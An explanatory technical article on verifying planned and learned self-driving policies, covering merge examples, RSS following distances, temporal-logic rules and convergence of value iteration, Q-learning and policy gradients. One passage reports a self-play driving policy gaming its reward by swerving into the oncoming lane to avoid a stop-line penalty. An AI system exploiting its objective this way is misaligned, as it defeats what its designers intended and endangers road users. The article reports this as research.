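# Verifying Learned and Planned Driving Policies: Convergence and Limits of Behaviour

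## What planned and learned driving policies are, and what a guarantee says

A self-driving car's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into steering, acceleration and braking many times a second. A planned policy searches or optimises over an explicit model of the car and the surrounding traffic each time it acts. A learned policy is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, which engineers have trained beforehand on recorded driving or in simulation. Verification is establishing what a policy will and won't do, preferably before it drives on a real road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines verification as producing either a guarantee that some property holds over an infinite set of inputs or a counterexample that violates it. Testing can't try every input in such a set, because the gap to the next car alone can take infinitely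 many values.

### One merge, planned

A car on a motorway ramp is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its lane joins the main lane 45 m ahead. A van in the main lane is 30 m from the same point and travelling at 10 m/s, so if neither changes speed, both will arrive in three seconds. The road fixes the car's path, so only its speed is left to choose.

PDM-Closed is a good planner to follow through this scene because its steps are simple. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it for nuPlan, a simulator made from 1,300 hours of real driving. The planner first forecasts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction. It then generates 15 candidate trajectories, from five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three sideways offsets, and simulates each for four seconds with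 a model of how the car responds. It scores the candidates on keeping to traffic rules, making progress and riding comfortably, and chooses the one with the highest score. If that trajectory would lead to a crash within two seconds, the planner brakes hard instead.

PDM-Closed uses a car-following formula to shape each candidate. The example here uses a simpler rule so that the arithmetic fits in a table. The car changes speed at 3 m/s² until it reaches its target speed, then holds that speed. Both vehicles are 5 m long, and the speed limit is 20 m/s.

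| Target speed | Car reaches the merge point after | Where the van is then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 0.4 m behind the car |
| 16 m/s | 2.8 s | in the same place: collision |
| 12 m/s | 3.6 s | 1.3 m ahead, gap closing at 2 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 4.6 s | 11 m ahead, gap opening |
| 4 m/s | 6.2 s | 27 m ahead, gap opening |

The 8 m/s candidate should score best. The 4 m/s candidate is just as safe but slower than necessary, and the margins at 12 and 20 m/s would be unacceptable under any sensible scoring rule. The van may brake a moment later, which would make the table out of date, so the planner executes only the first part of its plan and then plans again from the new situation.

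*Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Teng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the full form of the general optimisation problem behind this. The planner looks for controls u(t) and resulting vehicle states z(t) that minimise a cost J(z, u). The motion must obey the vehicle model ż = f(z, u), start from the current state, respect the limits on speed and steering, and keep the car's footprint in free space. PDM-Closed tries 15 candidate solutions and picks the best. Other planners run a solver, a numerical routine that improves a trajectory step by step. In model predictive control (MPC), the planner solves the problem, the car drives the first part of the trajectory, and the cycle repeats.

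### The same merge, learned

Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network for almost the same scene. Its inputs are the car's speed and distance to the merge point, the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, their relative speeds, and a few flags. The network has two hidden layers and outputs one number between −1 and 1, which is scaled to an acceleration. It does not forecast the van's motion or compare candidates, so any anticipation the policy has was learned in training and is stored in the weights.

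Yan and Liu's network receives processed measurements, whereas an end-to-end policy is a single trained system that turns camera images or other raw sensor data into a trajectory or a control command.

There are two main ways to train either sort. One is imitation learning, which starts from recorded expert driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a), the distance between the policy's action in situation s and the expert's action a there. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard problem with this method, which is called covariate shift. Behaviour cloning treats each situation as independent of the others, but on the road a small error leads to a situation that the recordings hardly contain, where the next error is likely to be larger.

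Dauner and colleagues found this with PDM-Open, a small network that imitates human drivers. In open loop, where the test compares its forecast with what the human did and its mistakes don't affect later inputs, it scored 86 out of 100. In closed loop, where each action changes the next input, it scored between 50 and 54, and in one scenario its errors built up until it left the road. PDM-Closed, by contrast, scored 42 in open loop and 92 to 93 in closed loop.

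Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with trial and error. It usually models the task as a Markov decision process. In the merge, the *states* are the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, and the *actions* are the accelerations available to the car. The *transitions* P(s, a, s′) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A *reward* scores each step, and a *discount* γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The goal is to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … . Yan and Liu's reward penalises departures from 15 m/s, strong acceleration and small margins to other vehicles. Their discount is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

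The value of a state under a policy π then satisfies the Bellman equation, v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)], so it equals the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Planning and learning both use this equation. With a model of the transitions, a planner can work backwards from the end. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) treats a freeway merge this way. It starts at the end of the auxiliary lane, where the vehicle must merge whatever the gap, and computes the best decision at each earlier step. Reinforcement learning does not need such a model, but it does need somewhere to practise, which for driving is nearly always a simulator.

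A reward only approximates what its designer wants. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play, with many copies of a policy driving among each other, and penalised them for crossing a stop line on red. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and one policy learned to avoid it by swinging into the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that they inspected. Self-play can also produce effective habits that no human driver would expect. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a little imitation to the training.

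### Most systems are mixed

Few current systems are purely planned or purely learned. Perception is learned nearly everywhere, so even a planner made entirely of hand-written rules usually gets the van's position from a trained network. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) deliberately combined the two, keeping the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model, and replacing only its learned planner with textbook ones. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen replacements scored higher than the original, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best replacement finished the route using the same perception, so the planner was at fault in at least those 31 runs.

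A policy can also combine planning and learning in a single decision. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), PDM-Closed drives until all its candidates score zero. A network trained by reinforcement learning then proposes actions, and a short simulation scores the most promising of them before the car moves. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end learned systems now keep elements of planning, including structured maps of the scene, whole trajectories as outputs, and safety filters.

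The best-performing approach has changed over time. In 2023 PDM-Closed beat every learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tried. In *CaRL* (2025), a purely learned policy overtook it on nuPlan, both in traffic that reacts to the car and in traffic that doesn't. Among the planners compared in *Mosaic* (2026), adding rules to a learned planner still raised its nuPlan score substantially. For verification, the ranking matters less than which parts of a system are planned and which are learned. A proof about the planning part of a mixed system doesn't cover the learned part, which may be what estimates the van's position.

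### Three things called convergence

People who work on these systems use "converges" in at least three senses, and it is easy to mistake a statement about a computation for a guarantee about the car's behaviour.

Solver convergence means that a planning computation approaches its answer as it runs longer. The answer may still be useless. Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles*, studied MPC with the usual quadratic cost, which adds up squared distance from the target and squared control effort. Suppose a car stands a few centimetres to the side of its parking position, perfectly parallel to it. It can't slide sideways. To correct the error it would have to drive away and come back, and close to the target that manoeuvre costs more than the small error it removes. They proved that, however far ahead the controller plans, there are starting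 points arbitrarily near the target from which the unique best plan is to stay put. The solver can find that optimum exactly and the car will never arrive. (A differently shaped cost and a long enough horizon cure the problem, at least near the target.)

Training convergence means that a learned policy's weights, or its expected reward, settle during training. Yan and Liu prove that if the rewards meet certain symmetry conditions, training approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no driver gains by deviating alone. The theorem covers policies stored as a table with an entry for every state. It doesn't cover the network they went on to train, though that network's training curves also levelled off. In 500 test merges, the trained car had no collisions among cars running the equilibrium policy, and it had none among cars following a standard reactive driver model. Among cars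 that simply held their speed, it collided in an average of 15.4 of 500 merges. These collisions don't indicate a fault in the training, because the equilibrium assumes that other drivers respond and the cars holding their speed did not.

Closed-loop stability is about the moving car: after a disturbance it returns to its target path or gap and stays near it. This needs neither a solver nor any training. Adaptive cruise control, as Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, model it, sets the acceleration to

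k₁(s − η − t_h·v) + k₂·Δv,

where s is the gap, v the car's own speed, Δv the speed of the car ahead minus its own, η the gap at standstill and t_h the desired time gap. Leave out sensor delay, and a single follower settles for any positive k₁ and k₂. A line of such cars is another matter. Working through the algebra, a speed disturbance is sure to shrink from car to car only if k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h is at least 2. With example values from Gunter and colleagues (k₁ = k₂ = 0.2, t_h = 1.5 s) the sum is 1.05. At the worst frequency each car then enlarges the swing by about 12%, and seven cars more than double it. Real cars did worse. All seven 2018 models that they tested amplified disturbances, and in a line of seven identical cars behind a leader, a 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's cruise control switched itself off.

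A solver can converge while the car stays where it is, and a training run can converge to a policy that crashes into traffic that doesn't react to the car. A car can also be stable without a converging solver, as it is under cruise control. Neither kind of convergence guarantees safety. Stability doesn't either, even when it holds for a whole line of cars, because the target itself may be unsafe, such as a one-metre gap at motorway speed.

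### What counts as evidence

The strongest kind of claim is a proof that covers every case within stated assumptions. A small proof for the merge, using the 8 m/s plan, assumes only that the van's speed stays between 8 and 12 m/s, however it varies. When the car reaches the merge point after 4.6 seconds, the van has covered at least 36.8 m, so its rear bumper is at least 1.8 m past that point. From then on the van is never slower than the car, so the gap can't shrink. This covers infinitely many behaviours of the van, but the proof doesn't apply if the van drops to 5 m/s, which is why writing down the assumptions is a task of its own.

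A probabilistic bound makes a weaker claim, that failures are rarer than some rate, with a stated confidence. Yan and Liu recorded no collisions in 500 merges among reactive drivers. If those merges were independent random draws from the traffic of interest, a policy with a true collision rate above 0.6% would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a collision, so the result gives a bound of 0.6% at 95% confidence. Among constant-speed drivers, the collision rate was 3.1%, about five times the bound. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies only to the kind of traffic that was sampled.

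Without the assumption about random draws, the result shows only that the policy managed these 500 merges, and predicting what it would do in the next one is a matter of judgement.

This order ranks claims by how much they cover, not by how far to trust them. Every proof is about a model of the world. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, prove that their controller keeps within its constraints and brings the system to its target from every starting state in a certified region, provided that the system follows the equation x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) exactly. The merge proof likewise assumes that the brakes deliver 3 m/s² and that the van is 30 m from the merge point. If the van is 32 m away, there is no margin left. Both nuPlan and Sisask and colleagues' simulator supply perfect positions, so results from them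 don't account for position errors.

The same self-play experiments show how much a slightly wrong model can matter. Sisask and colleagues had to vary the strength of their simulated cars' response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way. Without that variation, their policies made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, which is only another simulator.

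## Stating the claim to be verified

The merge proof held only while the van's speed stayed between 8 and 12 m/s. Someone had to choose those limits, but the claim "the car merges safely" omits them. A specification records such choices. For driving, it has four parts, shown here for the merge.

| Part | What it fixes | In the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The roads, weather, speeds and traffic to which the claim applies | A dry, level motorway ramp |
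| Assumptions about other road users | What the others may do | The van's speed stays between 8 and 12 m/s |
| Property | What the car must always or never do | The car never touches the van |
| Time horizon | How long the property must hold | Unlimited, if the car holds 8 m/s |

An ODD need not set the same limits everywhere. *When and How Severely* (2026) finds that, for learned driving models, a single limit on sensor noise for all six test scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them, and proposes a separate limit for each scenario. The property usually covers more than collisions. *FixDrive* (2025), for example, checks simulated drives against the traffic laws of China and Singapore.

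### Why no policy can promise never to crash

No driving policy can guarantee the most obvious safety property, that the car is never in a collision. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) expresses this property as a logical formula requiring the car's state to stay in the collision-free set throughout a chosen time interval. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a multi-lane road with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into the car, it cannot avoid the collision. A policy could keep the car out of such positions only by not driving, since they occur on any busy motorway.

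Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, therefore weakened the claim to "never the cause of a collision". Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It rests on five rules that most drivers would accept: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* states that a car applying RSS "will never cause an accident". This holds only if "cause" is defined as in the formulas and the car perceives its surroundings correctly.

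Another common claim is that the car always has a safe fallback. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) make this claim in *SanDRA* about a system in which a language model proposes manoeuvres and a separate program checks them a few seconds ahead. Alongside each manoeuvre, the system computes a fail-safe plan that ends in a state which stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill or, on a motorway, following the car ahead under a provably correct cruise control. If no new manoeuvre passes the check, the car drives the fail-safe plan. The guarantee holds only if other drivers keep to the assumed traffic rules, since anyone can run into a stationary car.

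### The RSS following distance

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS replaces a question about the future with a condition the car can check now. When one car follows another in a single lane, the condition is a minimum gap between them.

In the worst case, the car ahead starts an emergency stop at b_max, the hardest braking the specification allows. The following car doesn't react for a response time ρ, during which it may be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

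During the response time the following car covers v_r ρ + ½ a ρ², and its speed rises from v_r to v_r + ρ a. A vehicle that brakes steadily at b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop. The following car therefore needs another (v_r + ρ a)²/(2 b_min), while the car ahead, starting from speed v_f, travels v_f²/(2 b_max). The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max).

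If the result is negative, because the car ahead is much faster, the formula sets d to zero.

This compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough as long as b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the cars have equal speeds, the front car slows faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 4 m/s², the terms are:

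| Term | b_max = 8 m/s² | b_max = 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at the original speed | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Stopping from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 55.1 m |
| Stopping distance of the car ahead | −25.0 m | −20.0 m |
| **Required gap** | **40.4 m** | **45.4 m** |

A gap of 43 m is safe in one column and unsafe in the other because the columns make different assumptions about the other car's brakes. The cars, road and policy are the same in both.

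The same effect is stronger in the merge. With both vehicles at 8 m/s and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula requires 10.4 m. The merge proof needed only 1.8 m because it assumed the van would never drop below 8 m/s, whereas RSS allows for an emergency stop.

The formula covers a single emergency stop, but the RSS claim has no time limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the result by induction. A car may start moving only when its gap is at least d. If the gap later falls below d, the car must be braking at b_min or harder within ρ seconds. By the definition of d, it then can't hit the car ahead before it has either stopped or regained a safe gap. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe gap, and in both cases the same argument then applies again. A car whose gap falls below d therefore breaches RSS only if it fails to brake as required.

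*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked version of this result. It models RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that cars obeying the rule for driving in one lane don't collide.

### A traffic rule in temporal logic

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations requires a distance from the vehicle ahead that is generally large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Lin and colleagues turn this into

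**G**( precedes(other, car) → keeps_safe_distance(car, other) ).

**G** means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". **G** is one of the operators that temporal logics add to ordinary logic, along with **F** ("at some moment") and **U** ("until"). The predicate keeps_safe_distance is true when the gap exceeds a distance that Lin and colleagues compute almost as RSS does. They leave out acceleration during the response time, so the values above (with b_max = 8 m/s²) give 35 m instead of 40.4 m.

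Signal temporal logic (STL) adds a number, called robustness, that measures how well a drive satisfies a formula. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. The robustness of a comparison such as "gap exceeds d" is the gap minus d. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "not" flips the sign, "at every moment" takes the lowest value over time, and "at some moment" takes the highest.

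Suppose the car holds 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m while the car ahead slows gently, by 1 m/s each second.

| Time | Speed of car ahead | Gap | Required | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 40.0 m | 35.0 m | +5.0 m |
| 1 s | 19 m/s | 39.5 m | 37.4 m | +2.1 m |
| 2 s | 18 m/s | 38.0 m | 39.8 m | −1.8 m |

The lowest margin is −1.8 m, so the car has broken the rule by 1.8 m. The gap shrank by only 2 m, but the required distance grew by nearly 5 m because a slower car ahead needs less room to stop.

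The margin of 5 m at 0 s looked comfortable, although the car was two seconds from a violation. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, criticise ordinary margins because they don't account for how the vehicles can move. They instead simulate many possible continuations of the drive and count how often the predicate keeps its present value. The result is only as good as the predictions used, whereas the ordinary margin can be computed from the recorded drive alone.

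That makes plain margins useful to a regulator who can't see inside a policy. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) scored policies in a racing game and on a small mobile robot from recorded runs alone, then used the scores to guide retraining. The rate of satisfaction rose by 43.8% on average over six rules, but the worst violation became milder for only three of them. They also warn against comparing margins between rules, because a 2 m shortfall in distance and a 2 m/s excess in speed give the same number but aren't equally dangerous.

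### How a specification can fail

A specification can assume so little about other drivers that the car can hardly move. If b_max is infinite, the last term of the RSS formula disappears and the car must treat everything ahead as stationary, which raises the gap in the example to 65.4 m. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated following distances for two cars at 25 m/s that range from 1.4 m, when the following car has excellent brakes and the lead car has poor ones, to 727 m, when the following car has almost no grip and the lead car's braking has no upper limit. A specification that used a single distance for all roads and weather would therefore have to require 727 m.

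Stronger assumptions allow more movement, but real drivers may break them. Koopman and colleagues list many ways this can happen. Better tyres can let a car brake harder than b_max. The car ahead may swerve aside and reveal a much slower one, or slide backwards down an icy hill. The assumption that others obey the law can fail too. When Lin and colleagues compared *SanDRA* with recorded human driving, they left out the formal traffic rules because earlier work had shown that many drivers in such data broke them. Simulated drivers can also break assumptions, as the constant-speed cars did in Yan and Liu's merging tests.

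RSS deals with misbehaviour partly by requiring a compliant car to brake or swerve to avoid another car that doesn't respond properly, if it can do so without creating a new danger. In planning this manoeuvre, the car may assume that the other driver will continue as they are. This duty will prevent some crashes, but the no-collision theorem doesn't cover those situations.

A property can also be true for a trivial reason. The German distance rule has the form "if a vehicle is ahead, then …", so a drive along an empty road satisfies the rule without testing it. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every rule about collisions and speeding, and so does the controller in Rosenfelder and colleagues' parking example, which stays still a few centimetres from its target. A proof can have the same problem. If a mistake sets the van's minimum speed to 12 m/s and its maximum to 8 m/s,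 no van fits the assumptions and any conclusion follows. A verifier can guard against these problems by counting how often the "if" part was true, finding at least one drive that meets every assumption, and adding a property of the form "the car eventually reaches its exit".

Exceptions are harder to deal with, and traffic law is full of them. If a van cuts in at 10 m, the car behind is too close through no fault of its own, but a rule that always required a safe distance would count this as a violation. On its page *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, Mobileye says that a car should cross the lane line to avoid an object that suddenly appears in its path, if it can do so without causing another crash. Rules can also conflict. In one *SanDRA* test, a car approached a junction too fast to guarantee a safe distance without braking abruptly, which a separate German rule forbids unless there is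 a reason. No proposed action satisfied both rules, and the system fell back on its fail-safe plan. Lin and colleagues had already written an exception into the braking rule, counting a fail-safe stop as a reason to brake abruptly.

Writing out every exception soon becomes unmanageable, so Halder and colleagues rank the rules instead, and a lower-ranked rule gives way when it conflicts with a higher one. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. A strict lane rule would keep the car behind it indefinitely, but their planner may cross the line. Of five possible trajectories, the best passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, and the worst collides with it. A ranking is easier to read than numerical weights, but it makes the claim harder to check than a strict rule would. A recording can show whether the car crossed the line, but checking that it crossed only when every alternative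 was worse also requires knowing what else the car could have done.

### Criticisms of RSS and work on its parameters

Koopman and colleagues found a case that the RSS formula misses. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, but this time the following car brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead can brake at only 4 m/s². The following car would stop well short of where the other one stops, so the formula gives a required distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 0.75 m during the response time and by another 1.1 m before the speeds match, so a gap of 1.5 m ends in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. Someone who only copies the formula could easily overlook that assumption, and a robotic car with good brakes could well violate it. Koopman and colleagues add a term to cover such cases.

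Their more serious objection is that nobody knows the parameters. Braking depends on tyres, temperature, slope and the strip of road under each wheel, and the car ahead may have a clear track while the one behind is on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of this and wanted regulators to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads, because the values determine what drivers may expect of each other. Koopman and colleagues go further and divide the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", such as flat dry motorway or steep icy hill, each with narrow limits and its own proof. (Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded their work and employed Weast.) The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised which micro-ODD it is in. This is still a gap in the argument, but it is well defined and engineers can test it separately.

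Other critics object to the form of the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the RSS rules are equations of motion rather than statements in a logic, so nobody can derive their consequences formally, and proposes a logic of obligations and permissions. STL versions also exist, and *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) uses one that constrains only the car under test and leaves surrounding cars as free as possible. Hasuo raises the problem of coverage, since each driving situation needs its own rule and proof and there are a great many situations. The reply is that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow, and an incomplete collection still protects the car in the situations it covers.

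RSS also sets a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe, which human drivers don't. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assesses whether a competent driver could have avoided a simulated conflict. It relies mainly on a model with graded braking, which implements the careful-driver standard in UN Regulation 157, and uses RSS only as a cross-check.

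Most current work on the parameters tries to make them vary. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews studies that fitted RSS to recorded human driving and found that the average human values were not cautious enough for bad conditions and too cautious for normal ones. It proposes adapting the safety limits to the scene with a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text. This could shorten the gaps on dry roads without making driving on wet roads dangerous. But the gap then depends on a learned component, and if that component mistakes ice for wet tarmac, the RSS proof no longer applies.

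The response time ρ also depends on where the driving functions run. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) considers functions that run on computers outside the car, where any network delay adds to ρ. In the example at 20 m/s, an extra tenth of a second adds about 3.2 m to the required gap.

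## Checking convergence: planning computations and training runs

Before checking a policy against its specification, an engineer needs to know whether the computation that produced it converged. The strongest convergence results apply to small problems with a known model, and they weaken as the problem becomes more like driving.

They all start from the Bellman equation. The version given earlier describes the value of a state under a fixed policy. If the car always takes the best action, the equation becomes

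v*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) v*(s′) ],

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

### With a known, finite model

Value iteration solves this equation by putting a guess for the values into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by γ or less, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. If no value in the old guess is wrong by more than e, no average of those values is either. The discount reduces this limit to γe, and taking the maximum over actions can't increase it. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 90 sweeps with γ = 0.95 and 459 with γ = 0.99.

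Suppose a car is waiting to turn left. Each second of waiting costs 1, and a suitable gap appears with probability 0.2 in any second. The car can also take a detour at a cost of 4. Starting from zero, the computed value of waiting falls to −1, −1.76 and −2.34 in the first three sweeps. After ten sweeps it is −3.90, and the computed best action is still to wait. After eleven it is −3.96, and the computed best action changes to the detour. The detour is the correct choice, because waiting until a gap appears has a value of −4.17, which is worse than the detour's −4.

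The engineer can't measure the error directly without knowing the true values, but can measure δ, the largest change in the last sweep. The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 38δ for γ = 0.95. In the example, δ is 0.085 after ten sweeps, so the bound on the loss is 3.2, while the actual loss is 0.17. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) describes a stopping test that uses the spread of the changes across states instead of the largest change. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change which action is best.

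*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) uses value iteration to compute probabilities instead of rewards. For a left turn at a junction with another car and a pedestrian, it calculates the highest achievable probability of meeting a temporal-logic specification from each state. This version has no discount, so the argument above doesn't determine the number of sweeps. If the engineer sets up the problem as reaching a safe goal, the computed probability rises from zero and stopping early underestimates it. If the problem is instead to avoid a collision for k steps, the probability falls as k grows, so stopping early makes the car look safer than it is.

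The method also needs a finite list of states, and for driving the list is very long. If six numbers describe a merge and each has 50 levels, the list has about 16 billion entries. Another vehicle adds a position and a speed, which makes the list 2,500 times longer.

### Without a model

Q-learning removes the need to know the transition probabilities. It keeps a table Q(s, a) of the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and corrects one entry after each step of experience:

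Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The bracketed term is the new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. The update adds a fraction of this difference, set by the step size α, to the old estimate.

*Reinforcement Learning* gives the conditions under which the table converges to the correct values. Training must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, which usually means that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this requirement. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to only about 1.64, so the estimate may stop short of the correct value. If the step size stays constant, random outcomes keep changing the table's values.

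No training run makes infinitely many visits, and in driving some situations come up far less often than others. If a situation comes up once in a million steps, and training tries a particular action there 1% of the time, 100 million steps will update that entry once on average.

### Shared weights can make learning diverge

A table with billions of entries is impractical, so most systems estimate values with a function whose weights all states share. An update in one state then changes the estimates in others. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use a two-state example to explain what can go wrong. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the first state always leads to the second, and the second back to itself. All rewards, and therefore the true values, are zero. The function has one weight,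 w, and estimates the values of the two states as w and 2w.

Suppose training updates only the first state. The target is γ·2w and the present estimate is w, so each update gives

w ← w(1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, each update multiplies the weight by 1.09. Starting from w = 1, the weight reaches about 74 after 50 updates and 5,500 after 100. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it.

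Updating the second state moves w back toward zero, since its target γ·2w is smaller than its estimate 2w. With the same settings, each such update multiplies w by 0.98, so five of them are needed to undo one update of the first state. If training updated the states in the order they occur, it would update the second state far more than five times for each update of the first, and w would settle at zero.

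This failure requires three conditions, together called the deadly triad: states share weights, the targets depend on the current estimates (bootstrapping), and the mix of states in the data differs from what the policy under evaluation would produce (off-policy learning). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the standard deep Q-network meets all three. Recorded human driving is off-policy data for any policy that drives differently.

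Deep Q-learning nevertheless works more often than the example suggests. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on each of 57 Atari games, with three runs per variant. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Across the experiments, estimates often grew beyond a million, but they typically came back down, and none grew without bound. Larger networks were less stable than smaller ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

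A common remedy is a target network, an older copy of the weights that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally. It made the Atari runs much more stable, but in the two-state example it only delays the problem. If w has time to fit its target completely between copies, each copy is 1.9 times as large as the one before.

Linear Q-learning, where each value is a weighted sum of fixed features, does not diverge under a particular exploration rule. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) proved this in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, building on a 2024 result by Meyn. Researchers had long believed that even this linear form could diverge. Under the rule, the weights' expected squared size shrinks until it lies within a fixed bound. This does not contradict the two-state example, because the updates there ignore how often each state occurs. Bounded weights can still be wrong, and a policy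 based on them may rank the actions incorrectly. When the values are stored in a table instead, they converge to the true values by the same analysis.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights θ directly, in the direction that increases the expected return J(θ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that two related methods, PPO and SAC, dominate recent work on learned motion planning. Both also train a critic, a second network that estimates values to help judge actions.

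The clearest results concern a softmax table. It stores a number θ(s, a) for every state and action, and the policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp θ(s, a). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for one entry:

d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s, π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a there, and A(s, a) is how much better a is than the policy's average choice. An excellent action therefore gets almost no reinforcement if the car rarely reaches the state or the policy rarely tries the action.

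This method converges to the best policy if the gradients are exact and training can start in any state. After t updates, the shortfall is proportional to 1/t. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives (1 − γ)³/8 as a sufficient upper limit on the step size, which is about 0.000016 for γ = 0.95.

The constant in the 1/t rate can be enormous. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems in which the number of updates grows doubly exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients and a favourable start. Progress is slow when the policy gives the best action a probability close to zero, because the gradient almost vanishes there too. Penalising near-zero probabilities reduces the number of updates to a polynomial, but with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which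 is 64 million for γ = 0.95.

Real training also has to estimate the gradient from samples. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan et al., 2026) proves that an actor-critic method can get within ε of the best policy's performance using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes four times as many samples, compared with eight times under the previous best result. The theorem still assumes finitely many states and actions.

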